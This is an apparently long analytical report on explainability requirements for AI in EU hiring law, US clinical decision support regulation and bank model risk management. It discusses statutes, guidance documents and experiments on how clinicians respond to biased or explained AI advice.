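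The amended Article 113 postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the definition of a high-risk system, Articles 13 and 14, and the employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses AI. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave that date before the amendment, and the new text does not directly change it.

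The right in Article 86 already exists on paper, but it covers only decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. One could argue that the right already covers decisions based on hiring software, because Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly and hiring software is on that list whether or not the classification rule has taken effect.

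Article 111(2) makes that reply hard to defend. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed chapter applies, the Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The date is 2 December 2027, so every hiring system in use today predates it, and none can yet have undergone a change that counts. The logistics company therefore seems to have no duty under Article 86 for now.

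On the better reading of Article 111(2), Article 86 has no practical effect on private employers before 2 December 2027. The wording of Article 111(2) concerns the application of "this Regulation" as a whole and sets apart only Article 5, on prohibited practices. A court could still read it as covering only the duties in the postponed chapter.

Under the same rule, if the logistics company installed its software in 2026 and never significantly changed it, an applicant rejected in 2029 would still have no right to an explanation under the Act. This gives companies a reason to introduce systems early and avoid major redesigns. Hiring software changes often, so whether applicants have this right will often depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

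Until then, she can use the GDPR to seek an explanation if the score was decisive. If the recruiters made the decision themselves after seeing the score, she may have no European right to an explanation.

### Reasons for telling supervisors more

The Act's division of information follows an idea that Söderlund calls qualified transparency and traces to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Under this approach, expert bodies get full access to a system and promise to keep what they see confidential. Söderlund thinks the Act largely puts this into practice and also meets other conditions for it to work, such as giving supervisors enforcement powers and requiring them to be expert and impartial.

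She distinguishes technical opacity, where a model is too complex to follow, from legal opacity, where a company keeps it secret. Even a short decision tree can be legally opaque. European trade secret law protects information for as long as it stays secret and valuable, so outsiders can't wait for protection to expire as they could with a patent. But the law can require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities that need them for their work. Giving the information to a supervisor bound by confidentiality allows scrutiny without revealing it to competitors.

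Secrecy also makes a system harder to game. If applicants knew which phrases the hiring software awarded points for, they could copy those phrases into their CVs. But as with SCHUFA's points table, disclosure does no harm where people gain points by improving, for example by earning a safety certificate.

Supervisors may also be better able to use the information. The woman would gain little from a million lines of training data, which would also contain other people's CVs. Söderlund cites the legal scholar Sylvia Lu, who observes that most algorithmic harms are intangible and build up slowly, so individuals rarely notice them. As with refused credit, the applicant sees only her own rejection, while a supervisor could use the test data to find a penalty that falls mostly on women, such as one for career breaks.

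Authorities can also lack expertise, which makes it a less convincing reason for the gap. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* reviews a decade of debate in which several scholars warned that transparency achieves little if regulators cannot scrutinise complex systems. Söderlund has similar doubts about national authorities, which must supervise a very wide range of systems, some of which are technically opaque even to experts.

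The main objection to the gap is that a person can't contest what only an authority has seen. Nannini cites the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that people subject to powerful institutions need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", to represent their own interests and hold decision-makers to account. A supervisor has different aims. It might discover the penalty for career breaks, order the provider to remove it and close the case. Future applicants would benefit, but this woman might never learn that she had grounds for a discrimination claim.

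Other researchers whom Nannini discusses would shift the burden from individuals to auditors because few people have the time or knowledge to pursue a claim. That is a good reason to have auditors, but it doesn't justify withholding their results from people who do want to act. The woman could use the average scores of applicants with and without career breaks, and disclosing them would reveal almost nothing about the model's design. Secrecy and the risk of gaming are strong reasons to withhold source code but weak reasons to withhold these averages, yet Article 86 doesn't give her either average.

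### Matching explanation methods to the Act

To comply, an employer must choose a method of explaining the score. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* ranks ten post hoc methods by how well they suit each of the Act's duties. The researchers read Article 86 as requiring faithful, stable and short explanations of single decisions, which need not be complete. They take the technical documentation duty to require a more detailed account of the whole model, with no limit on length.

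The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on several properties, based on published research. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one. To score a method for an article of the Act, they averaged its ratings within each required category, giving less weight to properties that the law only partly requires, and then averaged the categories. The table shows the scores that their ratings and formula produce for four methods under Article 86, where the highest possible score is 1.

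| Method | What it produces | Faithful | Stable | Short | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share of the credit or blame for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that is usually enough for the result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple model around one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

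SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.84, and for the technical documentation, with 0.76. The rankings stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. The researchers stress that a high score does not prove compliance.

SHAP's lead depends heavily on its two perfect ratings for faithfulness, which are debatable. The researchers gave it the top rating for not missing any input that matters, although Fernández-Loría and colleagues found cases where it gave decisive inputs an attribution of zero. If both faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would drop to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. The researchers tested changes to the legal weights but not to these ratings.

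The study does show that different kinds of explanation suit different articles. A chart of the model's average behaviour suits the technical file but can't explain the woman's rejection, so the researchers exclude it under Article 86. A counterfactual about her alone suits Article 86 but not the technical file. The researchers suggest that companies keep detailed SHAP results in the technical file and show users simpler rules. This is sensible, but a supervisor and a recruiter would then read different accounts of the same system, and somebody would have to check that the accounts agree.

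### Why one explanation cannot be checked alone

A good explanation method doesn't assure the applicant that the employer used it honestly. Suppose the software scored her too low for an interview because of her career break and gave her missing certificate almost no weight, but the employer tells her the certificate was the reason. She has no certificate and did not get an interview, so the false explanation fits everything she knows, as would one that blamed the day of the week she applied.

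She could expose the error by finding a similar applicant who also lacked the certificate but scored above 60. Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg studied this kind of check in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024). They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar cases where the rule should hold. An auditor, or a group of users, pools many decisions and explanations and looks for decisions that contradict an explanation's rule within its region.

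Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that such an audit is possible with a large enough collection of decisions and explanations, but unreliable with too small a one. The number of cases the auditor needs depends mainly on the share of people to whom each explanation applies. The auditor needs more cases as that share shrinks, and for systems with many inputs the number can be impractically large.

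Suppose the woman's explanation applies only to people who match her on five independent yes-or-no characteristics, each shared by half of all applicants. It would then apply to one applicant in 32, so she would need about 1,600 randomly chosen applicants to find 50 people for comparison. With 20 such characteristics, it would apply to one in 1,048,576, and she would need more than 52 million applicants.

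Pooling helps because each applicant's result can be used to test many other people's explanations. But it can't make up for regions so small that hardly any applicants share one. The woman has only her own decision and explanation, so she can't make any comparisons.

The applicant's position is even worse if the employer doesn't say which applicants the explanation covers. If she finds someone without the certificate who got an interview, the employer can reply that the other person had more experience, and it can answer every other counterexample in a similar way. She can test the explanation only if the employer specifies whom it covers, and Article 86 doesn't clearly require this.

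A supervisor with remote access to the system has a much easier task because it can choose the test cases. If the employer claims that the certificate would have brought her an interview, the supervisor can add a certificate to her application and run the software again. If her score rises from 41 to 43, the claim is false. A few more runs would show how much the career break mattered. The supervisor needs the same version of the model that scored her, but no special insight into how it works.

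No one automatically compares the technical file, which describes the system in general, with the applicant's explanation, which describes one decision. An authority that received her explanation along with her complaint could check it against the file in minutes, but the Act doesn't oblige it to. This is a practical reason to connect the Act's provisions for supervisors with those for affected people.

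### Proving that an explanation came from the model

Cryptography can let the applicant check part of the explanation without seeing the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it performed a calculation correctly while keeping some of the inputs secret. *ExpProof* (Chhavi Yadav, Evan Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations. It adapts versions of LIME for such proofs and tests them on neural networks and random forests.

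For the hiring software, the provider would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing that model. When the software scored the woman, it would also produce an explanation and a proof. She could use a separate program to check that the score and explanation came from the committed model and that the software had followed the agreed method. The provider could not invent the reasons afterwards or calculate them from a more presentable model. This would greatly weaken the claim that trade secrecy makes verification impossible.

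However, proving that an explanation tool ran correctly doesn't improve the method it uses. LIME can explain a model poorly even when it runs perfectly, and it has the lowest Article 86 score in the comparison above. A company can also deliberately build a system that misleads standard explanation tools, and the proof alone would not reveal this.

The proof also covers only the calculation itself. If the software misread her CV and recorded a five-year career break, it could still prove that it had processed the wrong figure correctly. If a recruiter saw the score and then rejected her for reasons of his own, the proof would not reveal them. It cannot show that career breaks predict poor performance or that penalising them is lawful. Producing proofs also takes far more computation than running the model, so it is harder to do for very large models.

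Finally, applicants need to know that they are all checking against the same commitment, and that it belongs to the system the provider documented. A supervisor could establish both by examining the model once and publishing its fingerprint in a register. An applicant could then check her explanation against a model that somebody independent had tested for discrimination, without seeing the code. The AI Act's provisions on documentation and explanation do not require the register or the proof.

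## Clinical software whose advice a doctor must be able to check

When software recommends a drug, a doctor can check its explanation against the patient's condition, her training and the medical literature, whereas a rejected job applicant has nothing to compare an explanation with. US law relies on this advantage by exempting software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Explainability therefore helps determine whether the regulator examines the product at all.

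That regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose authority over medical devices extends to software for diagnosing or treating disease. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), the software industry pressed Congress to clarify how far this authority went. Congress responded with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed five categories of software from the FDA's jurisdiction. One is business software, such as billing and scheduling systems. Another is clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals about individual patients, provided it meets four conditions.

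### Four conditions for escaping review

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the statute's four conditions. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way, but the software must meet all four conditions.

| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Uses one blood glucose result from the patient's record | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
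| It displays or analyses medical information | Uses the patient's diagnosis and clinical guidelines | Uses a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a list of asthma treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for the patient herself |
| It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them | Ranks cancer drugs and shows the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without showing the full studies |

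The two products in the last row are nearly identical. Each searches a database of clinical studies for patients similar to the doctor's and ranks the authorised treatments. The cancer software gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and identifies those that best match her patient. The depression software does not provide the full reports or identify the matching studies, so the FDA treats it as a device, and its maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it.

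A software company that fails this threshold because it can't explain its recommendations may still sell the product if it meets the requirements for medical devices. A US lender, by contrast, breaks the law if it can't give its principal reasons for refusing credit. For software that meets the threshold, Congress in effect accepted the doctor's review as a substitute for the regulator's. That substitution is reasonable only if doctors who see the reasons find a good share of the mistakes.

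### What the software has to show

For software to meet the independent review condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies. A doctor can then judge whether the data came from patients like hers. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

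The guidance gives an example of a product that discloses too little. The software analyses a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and suggests options for follow-up. Its maker gives doctors a summary of the algorithm's performance and tells them it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still regulate the software as a device, because doctors can't see which items in the record it used, how the training cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

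A developer could use SHAP to list those variables, but the FDA sets no test of whether such a list matches what the model did. The guidance also doesn't specify whether a post hoc explanation is enough. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the conditions. The FDA evidently doesn't rule AI out, since it names AI among the approaches a developer might summarise for doctors.

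The statute also leaves a gap because it refers to what the software is "intended" to enable. The FDA adds only that developers may in some cases need to test usability, so a product can escape regulation without anyone having measured how often doctors notice its mistakes.

### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without first inviting comments, and made a minor correction later that month. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

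The main change from the FDA's 2022 guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA wanted software to offer a list of options, because it regarded a single answer as directing the doctor rather than advising her. The agency hasn't changed its reading of the statute, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. Under this policy, software may recommend one particular antibiotic, or predict a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The 2022 guidance treated software that gave risk scores for specific diseases as a device.

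If the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear how far ahead software must predict to qualify for the new leniency. Covington adds that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias in urgent decisions, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the software didn't alert her to it. Urgency makes this worse because she has no time to consider other information. The revised guidance makes urgency part of the independent review condition, so software for time-critical decisions fails that condition however good its explanations are.

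The FDA also asks for less detail than before. Software should now present the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the doctor. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the 2022 disclosure requirements virtually impossible to meet, and they welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. But they question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and suggested diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

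### Doctors who saw a biased model's reasons

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

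The participants diagnosed two patients without AI and six with its predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Another linked being overweight to heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

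Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Participants had a fair chance to notice the bias from the heat maps, which for patients over 80 highlighted features such as low bone density, a sign of age and not of pneumonia. Yet with the biased models, participants who saw the heat maps were only 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would make up only part of the lost accuracy.

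These estimates also show that whether the software helps depends on how often its model is biased. Suppose doctors make 1,000 diagnoses with the help of predictions and heat maps, and the model is biased in 100 of them. They would get about 40 more diagnoses right in the 900 unbiased cases and about nine more wrong in the 100 biased ones, so the software would help overall. If the model were biased in 400 cases, they would gain about 26 correct diagnoses and lose about 36. The doctors could see a heat map for every patient and still not know which of these situations they were in, but someone who had tested the software on enough patients could tell them.

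The experiment isn't a direct test of exempt software, because a product that analyses X-rays is a device no matter how well it explains its output. The participants also worked from written cases and couldn't ask the patient more questions. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study that found a similarly weak effect among specialists. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second gain was not significant.

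Replacing the heat map with a readable model may not help doctors catch mistakes. In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw a black box that made the same predictions. People who saw a readable model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But people who saw the readable models were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not professional property valuers, and a doctor might do better with a model from her own field. The result still gives some support to the FDA's new concern about overload.

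Some trials report that explanations make people more accurate, but a trial's design can hide overreliance on the AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so its results cannot distinguish people who checked each recommendation from people who simply followed them all.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

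A language model can give its reasons in ordinary medical prose, which a doctor may find easier to judge than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which included scans. The researchers did not correct the mistakes in GPT-4's answers.

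| Advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain over radiologists without AI | Radiologists who followed correct advice | Radiologists who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
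| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made the most accurate diagnoses, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct errors. The results support that conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often when it came with almost no reasoning.

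Much of the gain seems to have come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when asked to reason step by step, with radiologists then following more of its correct advice. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct. But format had no significant effect in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with the step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 96% with the list. Restricting the analysis this way also removed cases in which the AI's help had made a larger difference, so the result doesn't settle whether the format itself helped.

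Doctors shown the ranked list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't among them. If so, a list may restrict doctors' judgement, whereas the FDA preferred lists in its 2022 guidance because they seemed to leave that judgement freer. The evidence is thin because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and the groups did not all see the same mistakes.

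### The argument that explanations give false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated much of this in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor who sees an infection there may assume that it influenced the output and become more confident in the model, even though the model may have responded to something irrelevant.

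The explanation method itself can also fail, and a doctor treating one patient has no good way to tell when it has. Ghassemi and her co-authors therefore advise against requiring explanations for clinical AI. They regard thorough validation as a more direct way to make it safe.

The trials support the doubt that explanations protect clinicians from bad advice more than the fear that explanations add harm. In the Jabbour experiment, heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model, but they didn't make matters worse. Radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a ranked list with reasons than as a diagnosis alone, though the length of the list may have misled them more than the reasons did. In an earlier experiment outside medicine, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

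Defenders of explanations can reply that developers use them differently from doctors. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) used heat maps and other methods to examine models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and found that they relied partly on irrelevant details, such as text markers near the edge of the image. A developer who suspects this can look at hundreds of images and test the model on X-rays from another hospital, while a doctor who sees one odd heat map has to decide what to do about one patient, often within minutes. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept using explanations to examine a model as a whole.

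For doctors, the best evidence so far favours a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. That evidence shows higher overall accuracy but doesn't show better detection of errors. Another candidate is counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to differ for the model to change its answer. In a randomised study of 118 people described in the systematic review, these images did better than LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and trust is only useful when the model is reliable.

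Unlike all of these, the cancer software in the FDA's example gives the doctor clinical studies that she can read and judge without knowing how the software works. In another of the FDA's examples, software matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment guidelines and shows which criteria the patient meets. If the software has misread the patient's laboratory results, the doctor can find the mistake by comparing them with the guideline. A heat map gives the doctor no such independent source, because it only describes the model.

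Independent review is therefore most plausible for software that applies published evidence. It is much less plausible for a model that has learned its own patterns from patient records, even if the developer lists the most influential variables. A doctor could confirm from the list that the model used the patient's age and kidney function, but not that it gave them the right weight. None of the trials above compared these two kinds of software, so the size of the difference is unknown.

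### Who should find the mistakes

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering a process resembling medical training and licensing. A device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for example by testing it on real patient data or comparing its answers with clinicians' judgements. Devices would present a greater risk if they were more autonomous or if their mistakes could do more damage.

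These proposals rely more on testing the device than on having a doctor check its reasons. They are also at an early stage. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a policy change. The agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI "in a regulated way".

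Groups representing health-care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but the experiments support them on this point. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A developer can measure that loss across thousands of patients, but a doctor is unlikely to notice it in her own work.

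The discussion paper covers only medical devices, however. Even if the FDA adopted these tests, the maker of a chatbot for doctors would not have to put it through them if it met the four conditions for exemption. Doctors would still be responsible for finding its mistakes.

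## Bank supervisors and models that cannot be fully explained

Banks employ people to find the mistakes in their models, so a loan officer, unlike a doctor using exempt software, doesn't have to catch each one. This work is called model risk management. Model risk is the chance that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or because someone misuses a sound one.

Banks use models to approve loans, price bonds, detect fraud and work out how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so a model that underestimates the capital needed can endanger the bank. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

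### Checks that assume someone understands the model

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely a small firm is to default. The developers document their data, methods and assumptions. Colleagues who did not build the model then validate it, normally before anyone uses it. After launch, staff monitor whether it still works. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also calls for "effective challenge" throughout the model's life, meaning criticism from experts who are independent and senior enough to get the model changed.

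Some of this work requires no insight into the model, and some is impossible without it.

| Step | What staff can do with any model | What they can do only if they understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Record the data, the training procedure and the test results | Set out the model's logic and when it would fail |
| Validation | Compare predictions with what happened | Judge whether the design makes sense |
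| Challenge | Demand more tests or a rival model | Dispute a particular assumption |
| Monitoring | Notice that predictions have got worse | Notice that a change in the economy has undermined an assumption, before the losses arrive |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from supervisors in Canada, Japan, the UAE, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, but most implied it through provisions like those in the right-hand column. Many also called for directors and senior managers to understand the models well enough to challenge them. A deep neural network would be unlikely to meet such rules if they were read strictly, because nobody can conclusively trace its output to particular combinations of inputs.

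The rules are also strictest for the models least able to meet them. Banks rate each model's riskiness, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. Complexity raises the rating, and the UK's guidelines list lack of explainability as one source of complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic. Closer checks are reasonable for a model the bank understands less, provided the model could pass them. A model that is hard to explain could pass more comparisons of its predictions with actual defaults, but it might not meet a demand for fuller documentation of its logic.

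Models that banks buy from suppliers can be even harder to explain, because the suppliers may refuse to reveal how the models work. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used because the models came from third parties.

Explainability is a matter of degree, so two assessors can also reach different verdicts on the same model. The Swiss supervisor FINMA examined explainability more closely where a bank had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. Dutch supervisors have pointed to a different difficulty with capital models. These models' estimates must be "plausible and intuitive", but a machine-learning model may produce an estimate that seems odd to experts and turns out to be better than theirs.

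### Five weaknesses of explanation tools

A bank that can't read its model will usually turn to SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses that supervisors should know about:

- **Inaccuracy.** The tool may attribute a firm's poor rating to debt when the model was responding mainly to its industry.
- **Instability.** If the firm's sales change by 1%, the tool may give a completely different main reason.
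- **Failure to generalise.** An account that fits the bakeries in the bank's sample may be wrong for builders.
- **No ground truth.** Researchers have no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- **Misleading plausibility.** A false explanation can look convincing, and someone who wants to mislead a supervisor can produce one deliberately.

A bank's validators can test for some of these problems. They can alter a firm's figures slightly and see whether the reasons stay the same, or repeat FinRegLab's fidelity test on the bank's own model. The missing ground truth is harder to deal with because, although a validator can show that a tool beats random guessing, there is no agreed pass mark. The bank and its supervisor have to negotiate one.

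Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that banks may need several methods to explain complex models, partly to serve different audiences. But these methods often give conflicting explanations, as they do for refused loans, so a validator would still have to decide which to believe.

### When a model misses the standard

The first proposal is to match the explainability standard to the model's use. A tool that searches internal documents could meet a low standard. Models whose decisions the bank must explain to customers or regulators, or whose mistakes could be expensive, would face a higher one. A bank that wanted to use a complex model would also have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than a simpler "challenger" model in a range of quite different scenarios.

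Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay consistent, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For the most consequential uses, it would also have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a serious flaw appeared.

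This approach is more practical than a ban, and it puts the burden of proof on the bank. But a supervisor would have trouble deciding whether a model's explainability gap is "limited" because there is no agreed way to measure explainability. Circuit breakers and consistency tests are safeguards that work without anyone understanding the model. Human oversight is a weaker safeguard, because the doctors who worked with biased models often failed to notice the bias even when they were given an explanation.

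Capital models are a harder case because a bank benefits if its model understates risk, since it can then hold less capital and lend more. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a "black box" that staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence in a bank's ratings. The later Basel III reforms barred the most advanced modelling options for some types of risk and set minimums for the results of the remaining models.

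Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would extend both restrictions to complex AI models. Supervisors could allow these models only for certain kinds of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor than the one for traditional models.

### How an output floor limits the damage

An output floor sets a bank's minimum capital as a fraction of the amount given by regulators' standard formula. If the bank's own model gives M, the formula gives S, and the fraction is f, the bank must hold the larger of M and f × S.

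The numbers in this example are invented. A bank has lent €1 billion to businesses. The standard formula requires €80 million of capital, the bank's complex model only €32 million, and nobody can fully explain why the model's figure is so low. The table shows what happens if the loans are riskier than the model predicts and need €64 million, and what the floor costs if the model is right.

| Floor | Capital the bank holds | Shortfall if the loans need €64 million | Unneeded capital if the model is right |
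|---|---|---|---|
| None | €32 million | €32 million | None |
| 70% of the formula | €56 million | €8 million | €24 million |
| 85% of the formula | €68 million | None | €36 million |

The bank's capital can't fall more than (1 − f) × S below the formula's figure, however badly the model fails, and the supervisor can enforce this limit without understanding the model. The maximum shortfall is €24 million with a 70% floor and €12 million with an 85% floor.

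If the 70% floor applied to explainable models and the 85% floor to opaque ones, the bank could also free €12 million of capital by making its model explainable enough for the lower floor. This would give it a financial reason to invest in explanation, which it would not have under a ban or blanket permission.

The protection depends on how accurate the standard formula is. If the loans need €100 million of capital, the formula's €80 million is €20 million too low, and a bank at the 70% floor holds only €56 million, leaving it €44 million short.

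A floor can also weaken the incentive to lend carefully. Suppose the formula requires €8 of capital for every €100 lent to either of two firms, while the model would require €2 for the safer firm and €5 for the riskier one. With a 70% floor, the bank must hold €5.60 against either loan, so it saves no capital by choosing the safer firm and probably earns more interest from the riskier one. If the model ranks firms well, the floor removes useful information about their relative risk from the capital requirement.

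A floor also does not correct the decisions the bank makes with the model. If the model rates weak firms as strong, the bank will keep lending to them at interest rates that are too low, though it will have more capital when they default.

### Canada's guideline for 2027

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worked from a draft of Canada's rules. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal supervisor, published the final version, *Guideline E-23* (2025), the same month, on 11 September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The current guideline covers only deposit-taking institutions, but the new one covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and prohibits no type of model, according to Mondaq.

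During the consultation on *Guideline E-23*, companies asked for more guidance on explainability. OSFI, the supervisor, explained in its letter on the guideline that it had added some at every stage of a model's life. Before building an AI model, its owner should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a "black box" needs other controls. The company should then set explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. An independent reviewer should confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". When the model goes into use, the company should give explanations to the people who need them.

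The guideline therefore requires companies to have a threshold but lets them choose the level. A cautious bank and a permissive one could set very different thresholds and both comply, so the guideline's effect will depend heavily on how OSFI's staff respond to what they find.

A company can also approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them. OSFI's examples include setting aside capital for possible losses and making the model's estimates more conservative. This is close to the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, but OSFI's guideline is more permissive. It lets the company approve a flawed model without any compensating measures if those involved give a justification for using it, and that justification doesn't have to include better performance.

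### The American revision of 2026

The United States moved in the opposite direction on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance that had been in force since 2011. One of these agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 handbook for examiners. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook had called for deciding whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use.

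The new guidance never uses the word "explainability" and mentions "interpretability measures" only once, as an option for assessing a model's design where studying its theory is less practical. Another option is to compare the model with other models, so a bank could follow the guidance without explaining its model in any detail. The guidance also does not mention directors or senior management, whom many supervisors elsewhere expect to understand important models.

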